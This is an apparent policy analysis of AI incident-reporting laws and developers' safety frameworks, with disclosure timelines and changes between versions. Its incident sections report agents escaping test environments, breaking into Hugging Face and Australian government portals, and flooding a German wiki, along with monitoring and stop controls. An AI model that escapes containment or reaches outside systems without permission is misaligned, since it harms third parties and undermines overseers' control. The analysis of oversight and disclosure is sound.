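| Thursday, March 4, 10 a.m. | Illinois | Reasonable belief | No | Yes |
| Saturday, March 6 | First EU report on a cyber breach | Awareness of the model's involvement | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday, March 16 | California | Discovery | No | Yes |
| Saturday, April 3 | EU update, if the first report went in on March 6 | The first report | Yes | Yes |
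| Tuesday, June 29 | Final EU report, if the incident ended on April 30 | Resolution of the incident | Yes | Yes |

None of these deadlines runs from the date of the breach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's deadline as "within 15 days of the incident", but under the law the 15 days run from discovery. If the breach had begun on February 8, a deadline counted from the incident would have passed on February 23, before the developer knew about the breach.

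A reporting period that starts at reasonable belief can begin earlier than managers expect. If security staff had matched the attack software to the model's logs at 10 a.m. on Thursday, February 25, and already had strong evidence of the damage, the Illinois deadline would have passed on Sunday, before the managers heard of the breach. New York's wording is less clear. Unlike in Illinois, a developer there could argue that it has 72 hours from its formal determination, even if it reasonably believed much earlier that an incident had occurred.

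The damage threshold can also delay the state reports. Suppose the damage from the unsupervised attack was estimated at $300 million on March 1 and at $1.2 billion on March 22. The developer may have had no reason to believe the incident was critical until the second estimate. In that case, its reports would be due in New York and Illinois on March 25 and in California on April 6, five weeks after it first learned of the breach.

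The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness because it covers only a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent danger. If an attack disabled ventilators but staff had so far kept every patient unharmed, the incident might not yet count as critical, and the developer would have no clear duty to give notice within 24 hours. Any sensible company would call the authorities anyway, but the rule would be more useful if it applied before someone was hurt.

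### When a developer finds a dangerous capability

Suppose instead that on March 1 the developer concludes that an unreleased model has reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks. Nobody has been harmed, so none of the incident deadlines applies. If employees are using the model, the developer should assess the risk in its next summary of risk from internal use. If it sent its last summary on February 15, the next would be due on May 15, or later if it reports on a longer schedule. If employees are not using the model, officials might not learn of the finding until the developer publishes its report on the model at release.

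The EU rules come closest to requiring notice of such a finding. The developer will already have told the Commission that the model has passed the compute limit, but that notice doesn't show what the model can do. The Code also requires a signatory's framework to estimate when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The AI Office therefore receives a forecast, but the developer doesn't have to send a separate notice on the day it has such a model.

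The Model Report is more informative, because the AI Office learns from it which risks the developer found and why the developer considers them acceptable. However, the report is not due until the model goes on the market, and the developer could use the model internally for months before that.

The duty to update the Model Report partly fills the gap for models already on sale. OpenAI promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example by further training or a serious incident. But it completes a new risk assessment first, and gives no deadline for doing so. If OpenAI discovered on March 1 that a model could cause many cyber breaches, and the assessment took six weeks, the updated report would reach the AI Office by about April 19. By comparison, OpenAI would have to report a single actual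 breach within five days.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, though customers may keep using the old model for some time.

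Legislators had some reason to focus on incidents, since a death or a stolen file is easier to verify than a company's opinion that its model has become dangerous. Also, if the duty to report began only when a company formally decided that its model had crossed a threshold, that could discourage the company from reaching that decision. A better trigger would be the company's inability to rule out that the model has crossed a threshold, or a score on a government-chosen test, because the company could not postpone either just by delaying a formal conclusion.

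New York may be able to require notice of a dangerous capability without a new act. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the state's office may consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after an incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. They don't include notice of a dangerous capability, but the list is not exhaustive.

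### How companies turned the laws into procedures

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU. The framework's definition of a severe risk is based partly on California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also uses its EU Model Reports to meet California's requirement for a report on each new model. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework. OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and to assess the whole framework at least once a year.

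OpenAI's internal incident plan covers more than the law does. The company can learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff investigate, contain the problem and determine whether any law requires a report. If one does, they gather information from the investigation and remediation and send it to the authorities by the deadline.

Investigating an incident before reporting it could lead a developer to miss the deadlines in New York and Illinois, which may pass long before an investigation ends. At first, the states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer can amend the report later. OpenAI says it will meet the deadlines, so it presumably reports before finishing an investigation when it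 must. Its framework would be clearer if OpenAI promised in it to file a first report based on whatever was known at the time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 to "separate compliance frameworks". Anthropic published its framework for California, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, for which version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has no threshold, so the law seems to have led Anthropic to document a risk that the voluntary policy leaves out.

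Separate documents let a company meet a legal definition without narrowing its own policy to fit, and promise more than the law requires in a document it can revise freely. But they also make it harder for an employee or a regulator to tell which promises the company must keep. The state laws limit this problem by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. They exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

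### Better adherence or vaguer promises?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let states penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Before these laws, a developer that broke a voluntary promise mostly risked embarrassment. A safety team that wants to finish a promised test can now tell a product team that skipping it would be illegal. From 2028, Illinois auditors will also be able to compare a developer's framework with its internal records, which outsiders have never been able to do systematically.

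Companies still write the commitments in their own frameworks. The California committee noted that SB 53 doesn't "prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework might therefore advise replacing "we will tell the government within three days" with "we will notify authorities as appropriate". The vaguer wording is almost impossible to violate, so the company wouldn't risk a fine for missing its own three-day deadline by a day.

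OpenAI's legal framework has plenty of discretionary wording. The company "may" consult outside experts and "may" review an incident afterwards "if needed". It commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides which levels are acceptable. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

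It is less clear that legal force caused the vagueness. OpenAI's "as needed" fast-track clause and Google's heavily qualified promise to inform governments both date from early 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its precautionary default in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the change to the limits of what one company can do alone. Companies evidently had reasons to avoid firm commitments even without the threat of fines.

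The fines are probably too small to have much effect on whether companies make precise promises or keep them. If a company has a 5 percent chance of accidentally missing a precise deadline, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of $50,000 (0.05 × $1 million), which is little reason to weaken the promise. If skipping a promised test lets the company launch two weeks early and earn an extra $20 million, even a certain fine of $1 million won't stop it. The publicity from a state attorney general's lawsuit, and the evidence it might reveal, are likely to matter more.

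A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it. It must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but no official has to approve the reasons. A company that loosened a rule on March 1 could act under the new rule that day and have until March 31 to publish the notice. Requiring companies to publish a change before it takes effect would give employees and outsiders a chance to object.

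Legislators could make safety frameworks less vague by setting their minimum content. The earlier New York bill required developers to state their rules in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developers had followed them. The final act requires a developer only to describe "in detail" how it handles a list of subjects, and Illinois requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them.

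On balance, making safety frameworks legally binding seems worthwhile, because it gives employees, auditors and prosecutors grounds to act against a company that ignores its own rules. But legal force works best when the law itself sets the duty. A developer will have to report a critical incident to New York within 72 hours even if its framework never mentions that deadline. States could also set a deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities.

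## Reporting and disclosing model incidents

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 apparently caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage, so the states' reporting deadlines mostly didn't apply. The developers' own procedures largely determined who heard about the incidents and when.

### OpenAI's incident response plan

A company that handles an incident well goes through about eight steps. A monitor, an employee or an outsider raises an alert. Staff triage it by working out whether the problem is real and how urgent it is, then rate its severity. They tell the colleagues who need to know, then contain the problem. After that, they inform the people affected, the relevant authorities and the public.

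Under OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff rate the severity of each incident, but the company's May 2026 summary of the plan includes no severity scale and no time limits beyond those in applicable laws. Where no law requires a report, staff consider whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable", including under voluntary commitments. For example, if an OpenAI model damaged another company's servers and no law required a report, OpenAI would decide whether to tell that company.

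OpenAI also has a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents. The separation makes sense for most events, since stolen passwords and deceptive models require different expertise. But an agent that escapes its test environment and steals passwords concerns both security engineers and safety researchers, and each group may see only part of the incident.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

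Before the attack on Hugging Face, one OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were communicating, but the leaders who handled a server crash in July did not know about the agents' improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders apparently treated the crash as damage to repair, although the colleagues who had seen the earlier behaviour might have recognised a larger problem.

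OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI's first alert came on July 19. Its investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on July 21.

The public statement came quickly, two days after the alert, but the delay before the alert was a problem. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first had unintended internet access on May 26, 54 days before the alert and 56 days before the statement.

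OpenAI did give one notice early. By July 8, it had told JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited, about one of the software's flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) already covered flaws that the company finds in other people's software, but OpenAI had no comparable public rule for misbehaviour by its own agents. One case is weak evidence, but staff may well give notice sooner when a rule specifies whom to contact.

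After the attack, OpenAI said it was adding clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false.

This rule is much better than the fast-track clause in the Preparedness Framework. It has a starting point and a deadline, and the activity should stop if nobody reaches a conclusion in time. Its weak point is the severity rating, because an alert that someone rates slightly too low has no deadline.

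### How long notice took in 2026

Other cases took much longer to come out. OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to California's complaint against the company, as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian government learned of one case, involving a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

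In the spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a disused German wiki. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, and in September Google confirmed an incident from May. The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Delay |
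|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | By July 21 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | 10 days to OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | September 10 | By November 16 | 84 days to notice |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Weeks before the public | Unclear | September 4 from researchers, September 5 from OpenAI | More than two months |
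| OpenAI: six misalignment cases | October 2025 to August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | September 16 | Up to 11 months |
| OpenAI: escape during training | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Unclear | By September 25 | 5 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | Three to five months |

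These totals combine several delays with different causes:

total delay = time to detect + time to recognise the significance + time to decide + time to give notice

The 84 days in the Australian case therefore have two possible explanations. OpenAI might have known by the end of June and said nothing for ten weeks, or it might have found the case in old records on September 9 and called the government the next day. The second is realistic because the company was reviewing past model activity after the Hugging Face attack. The first would call for a notification deadline, and the second for better monitoring. Developers could clear up such uncertainty by publishing the date they discovered an incident along with the date it happened.

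Late detection probably explains part of the delay in the six cases from September. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025. If OpenAI's statement is taken literally, it noticed that case more than four months after it happened.

The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Another was the German wiki incident, which OpenAI already knew about before it was reported.

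### What counts as an incident

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings about the wiki on September 4. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

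OpenAI said it had stayed silent because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

The first reason is defensible if "security incident" is defined narrowly. The term usually means that someone got into a system or obtained data without permission, and a wiki exists for people to write on. The existing rules did not clearly say otherwise. The Next Web points out that the EU code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit either category.

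But the definition leaves out what made the episode important, which is that the agents had written to an outside website in ways OpenAI hadn't authorised. Knowing whether the website was protected helps in assessing the damage, but not much in assessing how well OpenAI controlled its agents. If the agents had instead reached a site with a weak password, the same behaviour might have counted as a security incident.

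The second reason is weaker. If a company reports only the first example of each kind of misbehaviour, the public learns what models can do wrong but not how often they do it. Suppose agents escape from a test once in January and 30 times in June. The company would not report the June escapes because they all resemble the one in January, but outsiders would most want to know about the increase.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by November 16 but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both figures are right and use the same definition, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the incidents.

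The two figures may not be very comparable. The attorney general's office calls the 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint describes them as times when OpenAI lost control of its agents. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes them as escapes from containment. IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. An agent that briefly reached a public web page might count under one of these descriptions but not another.

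OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He also described its work on misaligned activity since July as "extensive and transparent". The first claim is probably true, so readers can't use OpenAI's count to rank it against developers that haven't given one. But that claim does little to answer the complaint that the public didn't know about most of the cases.

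After the wiki report, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI uses "misalignment" broadly here, to include any breach of a model's instructions or safety limits.

### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

On September 16, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with the six case reports. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the system card for a new model.

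Any OpenAI employee may now flag a suspected case of unexpected model behaviour. The safety and alignment teams work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether the case affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. They then place it on one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
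|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Little further investigation needed | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | More technical review needed | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex cases, which may involve third parties or a broader safety review | No fixed limit |

The value of these targets depends on when the count begins. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports the same targets as Gulf News, but neither account gives a starting point. The count could begin on the day an employee flags a case or the day the reviewers assign it to a track.

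Suppose an employee flags a simple case on Monday, April 5, 2027, and the reviewers take ten business days to assign it to a track. If the six business days run from the flag, the report is due on April 13, before the reviewers have assigned the case. If they run from the assignment on April 19, it is due on April 27. If the agent misbehaved in January and nobody noticed until April, OpenAI could meet its target under either reading and still publish three months after the event.

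A more serious weakness is that the worst cases have no disclosure deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slow track. OpenAI could therefore have six business days to disclose that a model invented a citation, but no deadline for disclosing that one broke into another company. Complicated cases do take longer to understand, and OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to. Requiring a short first notice within six business days, whichever track the case was on, would have closed the gap without rushing the investigation.

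OpenAI also decides what to publish. Employees who think a case should be published but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This is better than having no appeal, but the final decision still rests with people whose company the report might embarrass. OpenAI says the scheme favours openness when a case's importance is uncertain, and it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

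Until OpenAI has criteria for which incidents to report, the broad definition of misalignment will leave a lot to judgement. A chatbot that exceeds a word limit has ignored an instruction, but that doesn't need a public report. One workable test would be whether a model reached an outside system without permission, hid what it had done, or affected someone who hadn't agreed to take part. The wiki case would easily have met that test. OpenAI could also publish a count of all cases its staff flagged, sorted by type, so readers could see whether a problem was growing without a description of every instance. The six reports don't include such a count, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat them as a measure of frequency or a full account of the cases it knew about.

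Anthropic and Google appear to have published no comparable disclosure scheme with target dates. California's law requires both companies' compliance frameworks to describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but most of the cases in the table of 2026 incidents fall outside that category. Google's internal review of a safety case after an incident doesn't involve telling the public. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards existed and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

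The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was separately working on proposals for disclosing safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. This could be faster than public disclosure because officials can receive details that would be dangerous to publish.

### Reasons for waiting

Developers have three main reasons to delay a report, and OpenAI's scheme allows for all of them. They may not understand the incident yet, they may have obligations to a third party, or the report might reveal a flaw that other attackers could use before someone fixes it.

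The Hugging Face case shows that the first reason is a real concern. By July 31, OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations and services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). A developer that publishes early will sometimes have to correct itself, and a lawyer might reasonably worry about putting a wrong statement on the record.

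The same case also suggests that an incomplete statement is worth making. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what had happened. According to Common Dreams, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. The later correction seems to have damaged OpenAI's reputation much less than the silence about the wiki did.

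Concerns about third parties and unpatched flaws are good reasons to leave details out of a public report, but not to delay telling the affected organisation, which usually has to change its passwords or repair its software. If a developer learns on Monday that its agent has copied a hospital's login details, a private call that day lets the hospital change them by the afternoon. The public report can follow two weeks later, when the old details are no longer useful to anyone. A scheme whose only deadline is for publication does not set how soon the affected organisation must be told, and OpenAI's targets concern publication.

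Some critics think the attention to disclosure gives developers too much credit. David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, responded to the July announcement by saying he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk. He is right that a prompt report doesn't excuse an incident. But people who want developers to stop certain kinds of testing need evidence of what goes wrong, and much of it comes from reports like these. It would be a pity if a company concluded that it would be criticized just as much for reporting an incident as for keeping quiet.

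OpenAI has also begun to consider past incidents when deciding whether work can continue. Its September guidelines for safety cases include the investigation of misalignment incidents alongside technical safeguards and operational practices. If the company required an investigation to be finished before a training run could resume, its researchers would have a stronger reason to finish quickly than a publication target gives them.

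### What faster monitoring changed

OpenAI now appears to detect escapes far sooner, according to figures it published in October 2026. Business Today describes three layers of monitoring. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and use of tools, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

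OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through this system. In the replay, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The real alert in July came eight days after the breach began. With 30 hours' warning, the team could probably have prevented the attack and would have had much less to disclose.

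The replay was a fairly easy test, though, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching that sort of behaviour. The figures also leave out false alarms, which matter because people have to check the alerts. If a system sent staff 200 alerts a day and each took 15 minutes, checking them would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time shifts. A tired team would then be tempted to rate borderline alerts as minor.

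The September 20 escape that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause was a better test. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

California's complaint, however, alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be accurate, because responders could have looked at the alert without acting on it. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, OpenAI's August rule gave responders 30 minutes to show that it was false or pause the run, and by the state's account they exceeded that limit by about an hour and a half.

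OpenAI has since made stopping a run much quicker. According to the technology news site ITHome, the company's November post on managing risk has a section on incident response and disclosure, and describes a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. Someone still has to give the order, and if the complaint is right, that decision took nearly all of the two hours in September.

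The public heard about the September escape within five days, compared with months for most earlier cases. Early detection made that possible, and the pause in training that followed would have been hard to keep secret anyway. But faster alerts would not have led to disclosure of the German wiki incident, which OpenAI knew about and had decided not to report.

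## How the duties to inform changed between versions

Developers often revise their safety frameworks, and a revision can remove a duty to inform someone without anyone having broken it. Companies tend to describe what they added when they announce a new version, so readers usually have to find the deletions themselves.

### How to compare two versions

The most reliable way to compare two versions is to start from the old one. The reader lists every sentence that requires the company to inform someone, noting who must be told, what triggers the duty and how soon it applies. The reader then looks for the closest match for each in the new version and marks the duty as kept, strengthened, weakened, moved to another document or removed. Starting from the new version works less well because removed duties do not appear in it.

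Some duties to inform are implied by rules about other matters. In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered a warning test before the next level of protections was ready. If staff decided the test had been too cautious, they had to write a new test and update the policy before training could continue. If they decided the danger was real, they had to define the next safety level and add it to the policy. Every update needed the board's approval, after consultation with the LTBT, so the directors had a say whenever this happened, even if the test had been too cautious.

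Anthropic dropped this arrangement in version 2.0, in October 2024, because its tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. That is a fair point about testing, but the change also let executives dismiss a false alarm without the board's consent.

A company can also drop a duty from its voluntary policy because it now has that duty elsewhere. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to test its models for skill at cyberattacks and to record any noteworthy results alongside its Capability Reports, the documents in which staff set out what a model could do. Version 3.0 omits this promise, but by then Anthropic had published a separate framework for California's law, which covers cyberattacks. Anthropic also promised in version 2.2 to provide summaries of the evidence whenever it deployed a model. The Risk Reports that replaced these summaries don't accompany each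 release, but California now requires a report on every new frontier model by the day of deployment.

Anthropic's policy gives the most to compare, since the company published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

### What Anthropic tells its board and trust

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to share the results of its threshold tests "promptly" with the board and the LTBT. The Responsible Scaling Officer also had to report to both every quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, "explicitly noting any deficiencies", and to tell them sooner about any substantial failure. Before each training run, staff would forecast the model's capabilities so executives and directors knew what to expect.

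By version 2.2, the notice about individual models had improved. When the executives decided to deploy a model after a full assessment, they had to share the decision, the underlying report and any internal or external feedback with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". The rule set no minimum interval, so the executives could have complied by sending everything on the morning of the launch, though even a few hours would have given a worried director time to call the chief executive.

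Version 2.2 weakened the quarterly reporting requirement more. The officer only had to update the board "regularly" on substantial violations and overall trends, and promptly on any violation that posed a material risk. The officer no longer had to update the LTBT, and the updates had to cover only violations of the policy, rather than how the company was carrying it out. A company can fall months behind on a security project, for instance because it can't hire enough engineers, without violating the policy. Under the 2023 rule, the directors and trustees would have learned of such a delay within a quarter.

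Version 3.0 moved the notice about models later. The executives now share their decision after approving a Risk Report, and Risk Reports come out every three to six months. In the introduction, Anthropic describes its governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". They mostly are, but this description omits a significant change in when directors receive the evidence.

Suppose tests on a new model end on March 1, 2027, the model goes on sale on April 1, and the executives approve the next Risk Report on July 15. Under version 2.2, the directors would have had the evidence by April 1. Under the current rules, the executives might not give it to them until July 15, 105 days after the launch, although the directors could read whatever Anthropic published at launch.

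The evidence directors eventually receive is more extensive. A Capability Report mainly argued that a model was far enough from a threshold. A Risk Report must also assess the overall risk, explain whether the benefits justify it, and review past decisions about internal models in light of what the company has learned since. Directors can better judge the company's general course, but they have less opportunity to influence a particular launch.

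The trustees regained some of their right to be informed in April 2026, when version 3.2 gave them regular briefings. Under the current text, Anthropic must cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses in these briefings, so the trustees may hear about a model well before its Risk Report. The policy now gives the trustees a stronger claim to early information than it gives the directors, who are not guaranteed such briefings but presumably hear a good deal at ordinary board meetings.

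The current rule on violations is stronger than the one in version 2.2 because the board's quarterly updates now include unconfirmed reports. A director who sees only confirmed cases can't tell whether the company dismisses complaints too easily. Staff can also choose who receives their report, and at least one option is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should bring in questions from people who aren't sure enough to file a complaint.

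### The former promise to notify the US government

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the ASL-2 standard, the baseline that then applied to all its models. The promise probably dates from version 2.0, because the procedural commitments in version 1.0 don't include it and Anthropic doesn't mention adding it in its notes on versions 2.1 and 2.2.

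The duty to give notice was stronger than it looks, because Anthropic's precautionary default at the time required ASL-3 safeguards even when the company was unsure whether a model needed them. That uncertainty was enough to trigger the notice, and should have triggered it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The clause also had weaknesses. It set no deadline and didn't specify which office to notify or what information to include, so a one-line email sent after the launch would have satisfied it. The notices would also have become less informative once every new flagship model needed ASL-3 safeguards, because officials would have received the same notice at each launch. To keep the notices useful, Anthropic would have had to raise the threshold for notification as its models improved.

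Two footnotes in version 2.2 described further contacts with governments, though neither was a firm commitment. Anthropic expected that it would "likely" share details of its tests with a US government entity if it kept training a model or deployed it only to a limited group instead of releasing it publicly. It also kept a confidential list of the weapons-related capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share the list with bodies such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The expectation about unreleased models addressed a gap that remains in most current rules, which tie notice to a model's release.

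Anthropic dropped all of this in version 3.0 and had not restored it by version 3.4. The closest replacement is the narrower plan to share recommendations on novel chemical and biological weapons with policymakers.

Anthropic did not list the removal in its change log, so its reason is unknown. It probably removed the clause because the clause depended on the ASL-2 standard, and in version 3.0 Anthropic stopped using fixed lists of controls to define what future models would need. An appendix explains that the company keeps the old levels only to describe its current safeguards. The clause could not have stayed as it was, but Anthropic could have tied it to one of the new capability thresholds.

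California's law is a weaker explanation. It took effect 54 days before version 3.0, but it doesn't require prompt notice of a dangerous capability. Anthropic's testing agreement with the US government is a better substitute for such notice. If federal testers already have a model, they learn less from a note that it needs stronger protections, though their testing may not reveal what worried the company.

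The clause was so vague that removing it may have made little difference in practice. Still, it was one of the few written promises under which a government would have learned of a company's doubts about a model, and adding a deadline and a named office would have fixed most of its problems.

Anthropic cut back its commitments to other outside parties earlier. In version 1.0, it committed that once it had ASL-3 models, it would exchange information with other labs about test results, national security threats and models that could copy themselves. It also said it would work with law enforcement or national security authorities in the most serious cases of misuse. Version 2.2 no longer included the exchange with other labs and listed contacting law enforcement only as an example of a possible response, and version 3.0 mentions neither.

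Anthropic explained in 2024 that it was replacing lists of specific safeguards with the outcomes they should achieve. That makes sense for a filter, which engineers can build in several ways, but it fits a duty to inform less well. If Anthropic finds a trick that defeats the refusals of most companies' models, it can achieve the required outcome by fixing its own filter to protect its own users. The other companies' models would remain exposed because nobody had warned those companies.

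### What Anthropic tells the public and its staff

Anthropic's duties to inform the public have mostly become stronger. In 2023 it promised to share test results after deployment "where possible", sometimes after a delay. In version 2.2 it promised summaries at deployment. Since version 3.0 it has promised to publish the Risk Reports themselves, with redactions. As GovAI points out, the reports go further than system cards because they assess the overall risk and explain why the company is going ahead. They also give Anthropic a way to state publicly that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

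In July 2026, version 3.4 added a duty to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version of a report. Anthropic also aims to justify each one briefly. The rule is a small burden on the company, whose previous report already complied, but it removes an easy way to mislead readers. A reader who doesn't know that a page is missing may take a short section on biological risk to mean that there was little to report.

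Anthropic's duty to inform the public about violations has weakened. Version 2.2 committed the company to periodically release information on internal reports of possible violations and on other difficulties in carrying out the policy. Under the present version, it "may" give public notice of a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. The policy would therefore allow Anthropic to confirm a serious violation, tell its board, and tell no one else.

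The rule for models used only inside the company has narrowed too. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model posed significant additional risks under any of its capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 limits this requirement to risks from misalignment and automated research. Anthropic may have reasoned that its own employees are unlikely to build weapons, but someone could still steal a model and use it to help design a pathogen. Version 3.3 also raised the threshold for off-cycle updates on new public models.

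Employees now see much more of the reports than they did in 2025, though less than in early 2026. Under version 2.2, most staff received summaries, and a smaller group received reports with minimal redactions. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the final, unredacted Risk Reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted copy to the rest.

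Anthropic explained that some information may be both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company. This is reasonable, since a secret known to thousands of people is hard to keep. But an employee who wants to challenge the assessment may need the withheld information. The minimum is also a fixed number rather than a share of the workforce, so it would cover 10 percent of a staff of 2,000 but only 2 percent of a staff of 10,000.

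In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to write procedures for emergencies, such as an incident involving model weights or the discovery of a severe weakness in a deployed model, and to run exercises to test its readiness. Version 3.0 contains no such promise, though the company may well run exercises anyway. An exercise can reveal that the person on call doesn't know whom to phone, or that the chief executive's deputy has no authority to stop a training run.

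### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), the Preparedness team was to send the SAG regular reports with the latest evidence and recommendations to help the company plan ahead. The team would also test models as often as needed to catch any real change in capability, including during training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In the 2025 version, Capabilities Reports inform the SAG about every model the framework covers, but they don't guarantee regular updates between deployments.

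The 2023 version also had a public Scorecard, one of the three main sections of the framework. OpenAI would regularly update it with its current assessment of each category of risk, before and after safeguards. In the present framework, OpenAI promises information about test results for major deployments. Readers could in principle have seen a risk level rise on the Scorecard while a new model was still in training, but now they may have to wait for the launch.

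The board's place in the process also changed. OpenAI created the SAG to help both its leadership and its board prepare for "the safety decisions they need to make". Under the 2025 version, the SAG must send its recommendation to the leadership but doesn't have to send it to the board.

OpenAI has placed its newer duties to inform outside the Preparedness Framework, chiefly in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 and the misalignment disclosure scheme of September 2026. An employee who wants to know whom to tell about a problem now has to consult at least three documents with different definitions. OpenAI could bring them together in the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced on August 18, 2026.

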